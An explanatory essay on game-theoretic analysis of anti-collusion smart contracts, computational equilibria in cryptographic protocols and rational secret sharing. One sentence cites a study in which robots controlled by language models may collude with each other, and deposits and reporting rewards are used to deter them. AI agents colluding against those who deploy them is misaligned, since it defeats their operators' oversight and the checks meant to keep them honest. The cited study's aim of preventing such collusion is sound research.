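Sequential equilibrium was therefore a stricter standard than this protocol needed, but the stricter check takes little extra work here. It covers every information set, so the designer does not have to work out in advance which decisions a weaker test would miss. Although the proof uses sequential equilibrium, the scheme's security does not depend on subtle reasoning about beliefs, which makes the scheme more convincing.

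### Why it matters that there is only one equilibrium

When Dong and colleagues analyse the Colluder's contract, they use the payoffs 5 and 5 in place of the branch where a cloud declines to collude. They can do this because the Prisoner's contract has only one equilibrium. If it had two, as it does with a deposit of 45, that branch would be worth either 5 or 15 to each cloud, and the leader's decision would depend on which equilibrium the clouds expected.

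Uniqueness also means the designer need not assume that the parties will settle on the right equilibrium. Blockchains run by committees, in which one member proposes a block of transactions and the others vote on it, show what can happen when the equilibrium is not unique. *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) analyses a protocol in which a member can pay to check whether a block is valid and can pay to vote for it. If the committee accepts a block, the members who voted for it get a reward, but if that block is invalid, every rational member suffers a loss. Byzantine members propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones.

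Suppose a committee has ten members, two of them Byzantine, and a block needs six votes. Checking a block costs 2, voting costs 1, the reward is 10 and the loss from an invalid block is 100. If the committee rejects a block, the next member in order proposes another. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues' results imply that this protocol has at least three equilibria.

| What rational members do | What happens | Approximate payoff to a rational member |
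|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks or votes | The committee never accepts a block | 0 |
| Everybody votes without checking | The committee accepts the first block, which is invalid one time in five | −11 |
| Members 1 to 7 check and vote only for valid blocks; members 8 to 10 vote without checking | The committee accepts only valid blocks | 6.6 for those who check, 8.8 for the rest |

If nobody else votes, a single vote cannot get a block accepted, so the voter loses 1. If everybody else votes without checking, the committee will accept the block whatever one member does, so that member may as well vote and collect the reward.

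The good equilibrium holds because each member who checks knows that their own check matters. An invalid block gets at most two Byzantine votes and three unchecked votes, one short of the six it needs. If a member who should check votes without checking, that vote could complete the majority, and the member would lose 100.

The natural instruction for such a protocol is that every member should check. A later working paper by the same team, *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, shows that universal checking is not an equilibrium. If all the others check, one member can skip the check without letting an invalid block through. Nobody can observe whether a member has checked, so the protocol cannot reward checking directly. The paper instead proposes a modified protocol that follows the good equilibrium, in which only some members have to check.

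In the published version, Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2024) add slashing, which takes money from committee members who voted for an invalid block. They find that the committee still accepts invalid blocks in equilibrium when the penalty is limited, and they again propose a modified protocol that produces only valid blocks.

Bitcoin has a similar problem. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) shows that it is an equilibrium for all miners to extend the longest chain, but that there are other equilibria in which the ledger splits into competing branches.

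Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by making honesty the most profitable choice whatever the other cloud does, but each cloud in the example has to lock up a deposit of 60 to earn 5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud with many clients would need a large cash reserve, and suggest pooling deposits or buying insurance.

A unique equilibrium is also unique only within the model. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) analyses strangers who agree to bid for each other's conference submissions so that they can review them favourably. When the strangers meet only once and cannot observe each other's reviews, the unique subgame perfect equilibrium is that nobody colludes. Each step of the backward induction is strict and needs no beliefs. Yet this kind of collusion is common and growing, so the paper concludes that something outside the single encounter must punish people who break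 the deal. The Colluder's contract is such a punishment, and a proof that covered only the Prisoner's contract would have been correct but would not have accounted for it.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the client is honest. This matters because a client able to make both clouds fail would have a reason to do so. If both send wrong answers and the arbiter detects it, the client collects 120 and pays the arbiter 40, for a gain of 80, whereas a correct answer costs it 30. Dong and colleagues leave dishonest clients to future work and expect that handling them would require significant changes to the contracts.

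The client's promise to call the arbiter is nevertheless credible, at least with these numbers. When one cloud cheats, the client pays 15 in total if it calls the arbiter. If it does nothing, the contract eventually pays both clouds their fees, which costs the client 30 and still does not tell it which answer is right.

The arbiter must be trustworthy and able to redo the computation. If the clouds are rational, nobody ever calls on the arbiter, but the threat of doing so works only if the arbiter exists and the clouds cannot bribe it. The task must also have a single correct answer, because two honest clouds could otherwise disagree. For tasks that use random numbers, Dong and colleagues suggest giving both clouds the same starting value for the random-number generator.

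The contract treats mistakes and cheating alike, since it is hard to prove which occurred. In the example, an honest cloud whose own computation goes wrong therefore loses its deposit of 60 as well as the 10 it spent on computing, for a payoff of −70. If that happened more than one time in fifteen, the cloud would lose money on average even when the other cloud was honest.

The model also treats the cost of computing as public and equal for both clouds. This simplification is fairly harmless because a cloud will not accept a job that costs it more than the fee. The client can therefore set *d* above *w* + *ch*, which is 55 here, and satisfy the deposit condition without knowing the cost.

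More seriously, the analysis leaves out payments from outsiders. Under the Prisoner's contract alone, an outsider could make cheating together an equilibrium again by offering each cloud more than 10 to send the agreed wrong answer. Raising the deposit by 1 raises the necessary bribe by 1, so the client can protect itself only if it can estimate what a wrong answer would be worth to someone else. The analysis also allows the clouds only one kind of side contract and covers only a single job. Wang, Ren and Song argue in *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* that trust built up over many jobs makes deposits of this kind ineffective.

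The game tree has no branch in which a cloud sends a correct answer without computing it. On a public ledger, the slower cloud could copy the faster one's answer and save the 10. Dong and colleagues prevent this by having the clouds publish sealed answers that nobody else can read. The faster cloud could still offer its answer privately, but the slower one would have no reason to trust it, because the faster cloud would earn 25 instead of 5 by passing on a false answer and submitting the true one.

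Finally, the clouds must be rational and able to think through every consequence of the contracts. Dong and colleagues consider this realistic for companies, which are more likely to cut corners for profit than to attack a client for no reason. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about robots controlled by language models. It uses deposits and rewards for reporting to discourage the robots from colluding, and reports that performance in simulated and physical tests was close to that of groups with no collusion.

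The payoffs leave out the cost of running the contracts, which was small when Dong and colleagues measured it on the public Ethereum network in 2017. The Prisoner's contract cost about $0.65 in total fees without a dispute and $0.88 with one, the Colluder's contract $0.42, and the Traitor's contract $0.53. These figures assume a price of $87.32 for one ether, Ethereum's currency. That price had roughly quadrupled by the time the team wrote its informal account. Most of the cost came from storing the contract's code, so a client with several jobs could reset a Prisoner's contract for about $0.01 instead of setting up a new one for $0.40.

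## What changes when the protocol relies on cryptography?

In Dong and colleagues' protocol, two clouds seal their answers so that the slower one cannot copy the faster one's. The equilibrium proof assumes that the seal is unbreakable, but no real seal is. Suppose a key of 128 random bits opens the faster cloud's answer. The slower cloud could guess a key, copy the answer if the guess is right, and otherwise do the computation. If guessing costs nothing, the cloud saves its computing cost of 10 once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, so it expects to earn about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ more than an honest cloud. A Nash equilibrium allows no gain from deviating, however small, so honest behaviour is not an equilibrium.

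A cloud with enough computing power could try every key instead of relying on a lucky guess. Game theory sets no limit on how much a player can compute, so a sealed answer is effectively public in an ordinary game tree.

Cryptographers claim that every efficient program has only a negligible chance of breaking the seal, which is weaker than claiming that the seal is unbreakable. A program is efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of the key length *k*. A chance is negligible if, for long enough keys, it is smaller than one over any fixed power of *k*. The chance of guessing a *k*-bit key in one try, 1/2ᵏ, is negligible. It is below 1/*k*¹⁰, for example, for every *k* from 59 upwards. The claim doesn't cover short keys, and a single guess at a five-bit key has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

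### Sealing a choice

A commitment scheme is the cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. To commit to a bit *b*, the sender draws a random string and uses it to compute a commitment, which it sends at once, and a key, which it keeps. Later it can reveal the bit by sending the key, and the receiver runs a check that returns 0, 1 or "invalid". Without the random string, the receiver could compute the commitments to 0 and to 1 and see which one matches.

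Halpern and colleagues require two properties. The scheme must be binding, so that no key opens a commitment to any bit except the original one. It must also be hiding, so that no efficient program *D* can tell commitments to 0 from commitments to 1. If $C_k(b)$ is a random commitment to *b* with key length *k*, then for every such *D* there must be a negligible function ε with

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(C_k(0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(C_k(1)) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon(k).$$

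No commitment scheme can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding. This one is binding even against a sender with unlimited computing power, because each commitment is consistent with only one bit. A receiver with unlimited time can therefore learn the bit by trying every random string until it finds the one the sender used.

### Allowing for negligible gains

The usual way to adapt the Nash condition is to consider only efficient deviations and to ignore negligible gains. Let $u_i^k(M_i, M_{-i})$ be party $i$'s expected payoff, with key length $k$, when it runs the program $M_i$ and the others run $M_{-i}$. Efficient programs $M^*$ form a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every party $i$ and every efficient program $M_i$, there is a negligible function $\varepsilon$ such that for every $k$,

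$$u_i^k(M_i^*, M_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i^k(M_i, M_{-i}^*) - \varepsilon(k).$$

The slower cloud gains 10/2ᵏ from guessing, so guessing no longer breaks the equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues explain that setting ε to zero would not give a useful definition, because efficient players often have no best response. For any program that tries to open a commitment, another may try for slightly longer and do slightly better.

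Like the ordinary Nash condition, this condition does not constrain decisions that play never reaches. Applying it after every possible sequence of messages, as subgame perfection does, would not fix this weakness. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) show why with a two-move game in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*.

The game uses a one-way permutation *f*, a function that rearranges the *k*-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Player 1 picks a string *x* and sends *f*(*x*). Player 2 replies with a string *z* and wins 1 from player 1 if *z* = *x*, and otherwise loses 1. With unlimited computing power, player 2 can reverse *f* and always win. If player 2 can run only efficient programs, both players choosing at random is a computational Nash equilibrium, because no efficient program finds *x* with more than negligible probability.

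When the test is applied after a particular message *y*, exactly one string *x* produces *y*. A short, fast program that prints *x* wins 1, while random guessing almost always loses 1. Even if nobody knows how to find this program, its existence is enough for random guessing to fail the test. Random guessing therefore fails after every message, and any other efficient program fails after almost every message, so no strategy for player 2 can pass.

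### A threat that averages hide

A weaker test would require player 2's program to do as well as any other efficient program only after most messages. Player 2's program could then pass even if a program with a few built-in answers did better after a few messages. But it could also pass while making an empty threat, as a modified version of the game shows. In that version, 0 stands for the string of *k* zeros.

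| Player 1 sends | Player 2 sends | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Anything else | −2 | −2 |
| Anything else | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| *f*(*x*), not 0 | *x* | −1 | 1 |
| *f*(*x*), not 0 | A wrong string, not 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose both players avoid 0 and choose at random among the other strings. Player 1 gets almost 1, and would get −2 by sending 0. Player 2 gets almost −1 and cannot do noticeably better without inverting *f*. The strategies are therefore a computational Nash equilibrium, and they also pass the test on most messages, since 0 is only one of 2ᵏ messages.

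But if player 1 did send 0, player 2 would get 2 by replying with 0 and −2 by replying with anything else. Player 2 can see this without breaking any code, so it would reply with 0. Player 1 should therefore send 0 and get 2 instead of 1.

Both players gain in this example when player 1 ignores the threat. Gradwohl and colleagues note that the threat looks more typical if player 2 gets −3/2 when both send 0. Player 2 would then prefer that player 1 not send 0, just as the incumbent in the market game wanted to keep the entrant out, but would still reply with 0 if player 1 sent it.

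### Threat-free Nash equilibrium

In a cryptographic protocol, each party relies on the other to play suboptimally at some points, because optimal play would mean breaking the cryptography. In the permutation game, for example, player 1 benefits when player 2 fails to invert *f*. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore require less of the players than subgame perfection does. They treat a poor response as a problem only if it keeps the other player from doing something they would otherwise benefit from.

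A threat-free Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces a threat at any point. A player faces a threat at some point if another action there would give that player a higher expected payoff in the whole game than the planned action, assuming threat-free play follows either action. Play after a point is threat-free if no player faces a threat at any later point. The definition is not circular because it works backwards from the last move, which has no later points to consider.

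In the market game, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Under threat-free play, the incumbent would share the market after entry, and the entrant would get 40 instead of 0. The plan to fight is therefore a threat, and the equilibrium is not threat-free. If entry cost 60 instead of 10, the entrant would lose 10 even if the incumbent shared, so it would stay out whatever the incumbent planned. "Stay out, fight" would then be threat-free, but still not subgame perfect, because the incumbent would prefer to share if entry occurred. In ordinary games where every move is visible, a threat-free equilibrium always leads to the same outcome as some subgame perfect equilibrium.

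The definition needs three changes to apply to protocols that use cryptography. First, it ignores gains of up to some amount ε. Second, it tests a player's whole plan for a round instead of its reply to a single message, because many gains smaller than ε could add up to a large one. Third, a player counts as threatened only if it would gain by deviating under every threat-free continuation, since the player cannot choose which one will follow.

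Programs with built-in answers are the remaining difficulty. Suppose a program for the permutation game stores the answers to 1,000 messages. It wins about 98 per cent of the time with 10-bit strings, because there are only 1,024 messages, but less than once in a billion games with 40-bit strings. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore use a strategy filter, which specifies the programs allowed for each key length and each ε. In the permutation game, a natural filter excludes programs that find *x* with probability above ε. If ε is 0.01, this filter excludes the program with 1,000 answers for strings of up to 16 bits and allows it for longer strings.

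A filter must allow every efficient program once the key is long enough, even as ε shrinks like one over a power of the key length. Otherwise an analyst could prove a protocol safe by excluding the attacks. Two programs form a computational threat-free Nash equilibrium if there are suitable filters such that, for every key length and every ε at which the filters allow both programs, the two form a threat-free equilibrium up to ε among the allowed programs.

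This gives the right answer in the modified game. In one equilibrium, player 1 sends 0, and player 2 replies with 0 to that message and at random to any other. Player 2 does not reply at random to 0 in any equilibrium.

### Flipping a coin by message

The main small example is Manuel Blum's protocol, which lets two people who do not trust each other flip a coin by exchanging messages.

1. Player 1 picks a random bit and sends a commitment to it.
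2. Player 2 announces a random bit.
3. If the bits differ, player 1 opens the commitment and wins. If they are the same, player 1 stops and player 2 wins.

The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so each player's expected payoff is 1/2. A player who breaks off at any other time loses. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that the protocol is a computational threat-free Nash equilibrium. Player 1's filter excludes no program, because the commitment is binding even against unlimited computing power. Player 2's filter excludes programs that correctly guess the committed bit with probability above 1/2 + ε.

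The proof starts from the last step, where player 1 already opens the commitment whenever that wins and cannot open it to the other bit. In the second step, player 2 cannot guess the committed bit well enough to gain more than ε. Player 2 could gain more only if player 1 sometimes failed to open a winning commitment, but opening one is always threat-free for player 1.

In the first step, player 1 might favour one bit or make a commitment that is easy to read. If player 2 still announces a random bit, player 1 wins half the time. If player 2 can exploit the change by more than ε, player 1 gets less than 1/2, because the payoffs add up to 1. Player 1 gains in neither case and therefore faces no threat.

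A further theorem gives a shortcut for some games by showing that a Nash equilibrium is threat-free if no player can harm the other by deviating alone and no other equilibrium is better for both. But the approach covers only two players who take turns. With three or more players, the definition would have to deal with collusion. Gradwohl and colleagues also don't treat simultaneous moves in general. They handle them only at the end of a game, which they needed for a protocol that replaces a mediator.

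Requiring gains to be negligible also excludes some useful protocols. For example, two people can exchange secrets gradually, so that whoever stops early is only slightly ahead. This advantage shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but only in proportion to one over a power of that number, so it is not negligible. Such protocols meet a weaker version of the definition.

### One simple game behind many large ones

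Halpern and colleagues keep the ordinary definition of sequential equilibrium and apply it to a simpler game. In their leading example, player 1 puts 0 or 1 in an envelope, player 2 names a bit, and player 1 then opens or destroys the envelope. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 by opening the envelope to show the bit player 2 did not name, and otherwise loses 1. The game is Blum's coin flip with real envelopes and slightly different payoffs.

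The simple game has a sequential equilibrium in which player 1 chooses each bit half the time and opens the envelope whenever the bits differ, and player 2 names each bit half the time. Player 2's information set contains two points, "0 in the envelope" and "1 in the envelope". Bayes' rule gives each a probability of 1/2, so both of player 2's choices are worth 0. If player 1 put 0 in the envelope six times in ten, player 2 would always name 0, and player 1 would expect −0.2. At the last step, player 1 gets 1 by opening a winning envelope and −1 by destroying it. Neither player gains by changing its plan.

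Replacing the envelope with a commitment scheme turns this game into a sequence of games, one for each key length. In each game, player 2 sees the actual commitment string and can tell different strings apart, so its information set splits into single points in the game tree. Each string is consistent with only one bit, so in an ordinary sequential equilibrium player 2 always names the right bit and player 1 always loses.

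A computationally limited player 2 can see the string but cannot work out what it stands for. To express this, Halpern and colleagues define when a sequence of large games represents a single simple game. The definition has three main requirements.

1. Every possible course of play in the large games corresponds to one in the simple game, with the same players moving in the same order and receiving the same payoffs.
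2. For every strategy in the simple game there is an efficient program that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, up to a negligible difference.
3. If one party switches to any other efficient program while the rest follow theirs, no efficient observer can distinguish the outcomes from those of some strategy that the party could have used in the simple game.

Only the third requirement depends on cryptography. Suppose a commitment replaces the envelope, and player 2 has an efficient program that names 0 noticeably more often when the commitment contains 0 than when it contains 1. No strategy in the envelope game could do this, because player 2 cannot see inside the envelope. The hiding property rules out such a program, because it would distinguish commitments to 0 from commitments to 1. The games built on the commitment scheme therefore represent the envelope game.

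The requirements imply that messages representing points in the same information set look alike to every efficient program, as long as all players use programs that correspond to strategies in the simple game. An information set in the simple game can therefore represent either a fact the player has not seen or a message the player cannot interpret.

### Carrying a sequential equilibrium over

The computational version of sequential equilibrium builds on the definition that doesn't use beliefs, in which strategies with rare mistakes come ever closer to best responses. Halpern and colleagues compare each party's program only with other efficient programs and ignore negligible gains. At each information set of the simple game, they average the payoff over all the messages that correspond to that set. A program that has the answer to one commitment built in therefore gains almost nothing.

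This differs from averaging over all messages, which hid the empty threat in the modified permutation game. In that game, player 2 could easily recognise the message 0. A message that a player can recognise and that calls for a different response belongs in its own information set. Because of the rare mistakes, the test covers this set even if nobody plans to send the message.

The main theorem is that if a sequence of games represents a simple game with perfect recall, every sequential equilibrium of the simple game becomes a computational sequential equilibrium of the sequence. The same holds for Nash equilibria. A designer can therefore analyse a protocol with envelopes using the methods for ordinary games, then separately show that the cryptography represents the envelopes.

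This result also assumes some off-path beliefs. A party that receives an odd message must explain it as a deviation in the simple game. For example, if player 1 sent a commitment with a peculiar pattern, player 2 would not treat the pattern as a signal. The assumption is convenient for the proof, but a real recipient might well infer something from the pattern.

The theorem does not work in reverse, because the large games can have extra equilibria. Halpern and colleagues change the envelope game so that both players get 1 if their bits match, 0 if they differ, and −1 if the envelope stays shut. The simple game has three Nash equilibria: both choose 0, both choose 1, or both choose at random, in which case they match only half the time. With a commitment scheme, player 1 can choose the bit at random but use a key that player 2 already knows, so player 2 can read the bit and always match it.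 No strategies in the simple game produce random bits that always match, because player 2 cannot see player 1's bit before choosing.

A proof that a simplified game has only one equilibrium does not show that the real protocol has only one. Dong and colleagues' uniqueness proof assumes that neither cloud can read the other's sealed answer, but a cloud could choose to seal its answer in a way that lets the other read it. Someone would have to check separately whether this creates new equilibria.

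The approach also depends on finding a suitable simple game. It does not yet cover commitment schemes that are binding only against efficient senders, because the same string might then open as either 0 or 1 and would not correspond to a single move. Some protocols take several steps to carry out one step of the simple game, which violates the requirement that the protocol and the simple game have the same number of moves.

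### Comparing samples instead of expectations

Both definitions so far use expected payoffs, so a negligible chance of success can still matter if the prize is large enough. *Pseudo-Equilibria* illustrates this with a game in which player 1 commits to *k* random bits and player 2 tries to guess them, receiving a prize that starts at 1 and doubles with every correct bit. Guessing at random earns player 2 (3/2)ᵏ on average, while breaking the commitment earns 2ᵏ. With *k* = 100, an attack that worked once in 2⁵⁰ attempts would add about 10¹⁵ to player 2's expected payoff. The hiding property does not rule out such an attack, so it does not imply that random guessing is a computational Nash equilibrium.

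The remedy is to compare what a player would actually observe. Suppose a player could run the game many times while following the protocol, and equally often while deviating, and then compare the average payoffs. Let $\bar U$ be the average from following the protocol and $\bar U'$ the average from deviating, each over $k^d$ independent runs. The strategies are a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player, every deviation and every constant $c \ge 1$, there is a constant $d > c$ such that for all long enough keys,

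$$\Pr[\bar U' \ge \bar U] - \Pr[\bar U \ge \bar U'] < \frac{1}{k^c}.$$

The deviation must not outperform the protocol noticeably more often than the reverse. In an ordinary game with fixed, bounded payoffs, this is equivalent to the Nash condition, because average payoffs over many runs get close to the expected payoffs.

The two conditions differ when payoffs grow with the key length. Suppose one strategy pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another pays 2²ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ and nothing otherwise. The first has an expected payoff of 1 and the second 2ᵏ. But with *k* = 100, a player who ran the second strategy a million times would have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of winning the prize, so the first strategy would almost certainly have the higher sample average.

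The replacement theorem in *Pseudo-Equilibria* lets a designer start with an ideal tool, such as a perfect envelope, and replace it with a cryptographic protocol that securely imitates it. If some strategies are a pseudo-Nash equilibrium with the ideal tool, the corresponding strategies are a pseudo-Nash equilibrium with the real protocol. The proof uses the standard definition of security, under which anything a deviating party can do to the real protocol has a counterpart against the ideal tool, and no efficient program can tell the two apart. The payoffs are then also indistinguishable, so comparing average payoffs gives the same result in both games. A profitable deviation in the real game would therefore have a profitable counterpart in the ideal game.

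### How much do enormous payoffs matter?

Large payoffs can do more than tempt someone to attack the code. *Pseudo-Equilibria* describes an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and bidders also want to know who values the item most. The auctioneer publishes the sealed bids in scrambled order and opens only the second-highest. If the scrambling is perfect, bidding one's true value is an equilibrium.

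With real scrambling, someone could bid absurdly high and win, so that the auctioneer opens the bid of the person who values the item most, and then try to undo the scrambling to identify that person. If overbidding costs 10 and the attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the bidder gains on average only if learning the name is worth more than about 3 × 10³⁹.

Most protocols do not have stakes like this. Deposits and fees do not grow with the key length, and a 1/2¹²⁸ chance of winning a billion dollars is worth about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ dollars. The objection is also weaker against the carry-over theorem of Halpern and colleagues than against computational Nash equilibrium in general. The large games in the theorem have the same payoffs as one fixed simple game, so their payoffs cannot grow.

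Pseudo-Nash equilibrium is still useful when payoffs grow, or when a designer wants a condition that non-cryptographers can apply. Its drawback is that it departs from expected payoffs, which most of game theory uses to describe what players want.

### Pseudo-Nash equilibrium does not test each stage

*Pseudo-Equilibria* defines its condition for games in which each player chooses a whole program at the start. It considers only changes to one player's program while the others keep theirs, so, like the Nash condition, it doesn't rule out empty threats. In the modified permutation game, "both avoid 0 and choose at random" is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium even though it still relies on an empty threat. Player 1 gets −2 by sending 0 if player 2's program stays fixed, and no efficient program helps player 2 often enough to show up in the samples.

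A protocol that *Pseudo-Equilibria* presents as a success for the notion shows the same weakness. Three people each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to learn it. Each gets 2ᵏ if all of them learn it, slightly more than twice that for learning it alone, and 1 if nobody learns it. Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague's protocol for this situation runs in iterations, each with a 1-in-27 chance that all three reveal their shares. Anyone who withholds a share risks ending the protocol before learning the secret, which is enough to deter cheating as long as more iterations may follow.

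The protocol has no fixed end, so *Pseudo-Equilibria* considers a version that stops after about *k* iterations. Play reaches the last iteration with probability (26/27)ᵏ, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for *k* = 1,000. This version is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium because what happens in the last iteration almost never affects the samples. It is not a computational Nash equilibrium, because a player who withholds a share in the last iteration gains about 2ᵏ if the others reveal theirs, which outweighs the small chance of getting that far.

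Sequential rationality raises a more basic problem. Anyone who did reach the last iteration would withhold their share, since there would be no later iteration to lose. If everyone expects that, the same reasoning applies to the iteration before, and so on back to the first, so nobody ever reveals a share. A protocol can therefore be a pseudo-Nash equilibrium without being sequentially rational.

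The replacement theorem is also limited to cryptography that relies on facts about the world, such as the difficulty of some computation. It does not cover tools that work only if people behave in a certain way. This matters for smart contracts because the blockchains they run on are secure on the assumption that honest participants control most of the computing power or deposits, and rational participants may have reasons not to be honest.

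In one example from *Pseudo-Equilibria*, a miner earns a large reward for finishing a task quickly, as measured by the times recorded on the blockchain. With an ideal ledger, the miner does best to work slowly and take a small reward, because working fast costs too much. On some real blockchains, a miner can manipulate the recorded times and collect the large reward without the work. A designer who treats the ledger as ideal would miss this deviation.

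### Choosing between the three

The three approaches differ in what an analyst must supply and in what the resulting proof covers.

| | Computational threat-free Nash | Computational sequential equilibrium | Pseudo-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two, taking turns | Two or more, with hidden moves allowed | Two or more |
| What the analyst supplies | A filter for each player's programs | A simple game that the protocol represents | An ideal tool and a protocol that securely imitates it |
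| How it compares payoffs | Expected payoffs, ignoring gains up to ε | Expected payoffs, ignoring negligible gains | Averages over a limited number of runs |
| What carries over from an ideal game | No general theorem | Nash and sequential equilibria | Pseudo-Nash equilibria, and Nash equilibria of fixed games with bounded payoffs |
| Rules out empty threats | Yes | Yes | No |

For a protocol that relies on penalties nobody expects to impose, computational sequential equilibrium is usually the best choice because the analyst can examine every information set of the simple game, including those that play never reaches, and the result carries over to the real protocol. Threat-free Nash equilibrium is an alternative for two-party protocols that have no suitable simple game. A pseudo-Nash proof needs a separate argument that the parties would carry out their threats.

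Each approach's guarantees still apply only to long enough keys, whereas a real protocol uses a key of one particular length. *Pseudo-Equilibria* notes that standard cryptographic proofs limit an attacker's chances as keys grow but don't give the exact chances for a given key. A designer therefore has to estimate how likely an attacker with a realistic budget is to break the chosen key, multiply that by what success would be worth, and check that the result is smaller than what the attacker would lose by trying.

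## Can rational parties replace a trusted intermediary?

Escrow companies, arbiters and referees cost money, and their users have to trust them. Cryptographers can often replace such an intermediary with a protocol that lets the parties produce the same result themselves, provided that enough of them follow it. Rational parties follow it only if it is in their interest. If that incentive fails, it is usually near the end, when one party already has what it wants and the others are still waiting.

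### A secret held in pieces

Suppose two company founders want to lock away a password so that neither can use it alone. A dealer can split it between them with the secret-sharing scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979. The dealer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each founder one point on the line. The two points together determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. The scheme extends to larger groups by using curves instead of lines, so that any *t* people can recover the secret and fewer than *t* learn nothing.

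Shamir's scheme assumes that enough people will pool their shares. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) drops that assumption. Each party mainly wants to learn the secret, and secondarily wants as few others as possible to learn it. Suppose a founder's payoff is $U^+ = 10$ if only that founder learns the secret, $U = 6$ if both do, $U^- = 1$ if neither does, and 0 if only the other does. If the founders send their shares at the same time, the first founder's payoffs are as follows.

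| First founder | Second founder sends | Second founder withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Sends | 6 | 0 |
| Withholds | 10 | 1 |

Withholding is better in both columns, so neither founder sends anything, and both end with 1 instead of 6.

The temptation to withhold a share is weaker when more people are present than the scheme needs. If five people hold shares and any three shares are enough, one person's share makes no difference when the other four send theirs, so everyone sending is a Nash equilibrium. But if exactly two others send, a person who withholds still learns the secret, while the two who sent do not. Withholding therefore weakly dominates sending, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better.

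Extra rounds do not help if everyone knows which round is the last. No party has a reason to cooperate in that round, so none has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague prove that no protocol with a commonly known limit on its length can work if the parties repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies. The same is true of protocols that compute a joint result from several people's private data, and all the standard ones had such a limit.

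### Hiding which round counts

The solution is to keep the parties from knowing which round is decisive. In Halpern and Teague's protocol for three people, each tosses a coin, and they jointly compute whether the number of heads is odd without revealing the individual tosses. Each person sends their share only if their own coin shows heads and the number of heads is odd. That person then knows that either all three coins show heads or only theirs does. If each coin shows heads with probability 1/3, the probability that all three do, given what this person knows, is 1/5. Someone who withholds their share therefore has a one in five chance of learning the secret alone. Otherwise the others notice and stop, and nobody ever learns it. With the payoffs above, cheating has an expected payoff of 2.8, compared with 6 for honesty.

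Halpern and Teague also claimed that no such protocol could exist for two people. *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) gives one. The earlier proof assumed that the dealer only hands out shares of the true secret, but Gordon and Katz let the dealer hand out shares of dummy values too. If the secret is a four-digit code, for example, a dummy could be any number above 9999.

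1. At the start of each round, the dealer prepares fresh shares for both parties. With probability β they are shares of the real secret, and otherwise they are shares of a dummy.
2. Both parties send each other their shares at the same time.
3. If the shares give a possible secret, the parties have it and stop. If they give a dummy, the parties go on to the next round.
4. If a party withholds its share, the other never sends one again.

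A party cannot tell from its own share whether the round is real. If it follows the protocol, both parties eventually learn the secret and it gets $U$. If it withholds its share, it learns the secret alone with probability β, and with probability 1 − β it faces silence and never learns it. Honesty is at least as good if

$$U \;\ge\; \beta U^+ + (1-\beta)U^-, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \beta \;\le\; \frac{U-U^-}{U^+-U^-}.$$

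With payoffs of 10, 6 and 1, β can be at most 5/9. At β = 1/2, cheating is worth 5.5 and the protocol takes two rounds on average. The limit falls as learning the secret alone becomes more valuable. If that were worth 100 instead of 10, β could be at most about 0.05, and the protocol would take about 20 rounds on average. A dealer who does not know the parties' payoffs has to choose β low enough for the greediest party it expects.

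Gordon and Katz's protocol needs the two messages to be simultaneous. Otherwise each party would wait to see the other's share, and neither would send one. Some later protocols do not have this requirement.

A dealer who must return in every round is little better than a trusted intermediary, so Gordon and Katz describe how the parties can replace the dealer after the start. The dealer hands out signed shares once, and in every round the parties run a joint computation that produces fresh shares of either the secret or a dummy. If that computation relies on ordinary cryptography, the protocol again has an implicit deadline. Kol and Naor point out that the earlier cryptographic solutions all had an upper limit on their length, exponential in the key size. Although this limit is very distant, backward induction works from any last round.

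Kol and Naor show that cryptographic protocols can avoid such a limit. In a companion study, *Games For Exchanging Information*, they look for protocols in which the parties communicate only over a broadcast channel. No protocol can have all the properties they want if the parties' values come from a limited range, but they give a scheme whose shares can be arbitrarily large. It is doubtful that a deadline after an exponential number of rounds matters much to real parties, since they would finish after a few rounds and not expect to reach the last one.

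The same method can deliver the result of a joint computation. The parties first compute shares of the result, then reveal them over several rounds without knowing which round is the real one. But no protocol can fix a problem that would exist even with a trusted intermediary. Halpern and Teague give the example of several people who each hold a private bit and want to know whether the number of ones is odd. One person can lie about their bit, flip the answer they receive to get the correct one, and leave everyone else with the wrong answer. Their protocol therefore covers only functions for which telling the truth to a trusted party would be an equilibrium.

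### Is silence a credible punishment?

Both of these studies use a Nash equilibrium that survives the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Gradwohl and colleagues found that nearly all earlier work in rational cryptography relied on similar notions, none of which requires rational play at every stage. Some required that any deviation leave the deviating party worse off, and others that the equilibrium withstand small trembles. The few exceptions changed the setting. For example, Ong, Parkes and colleagues, in *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, give a simple way for many rational parties to reconstruct a secret, but a few of the parties must be honest.

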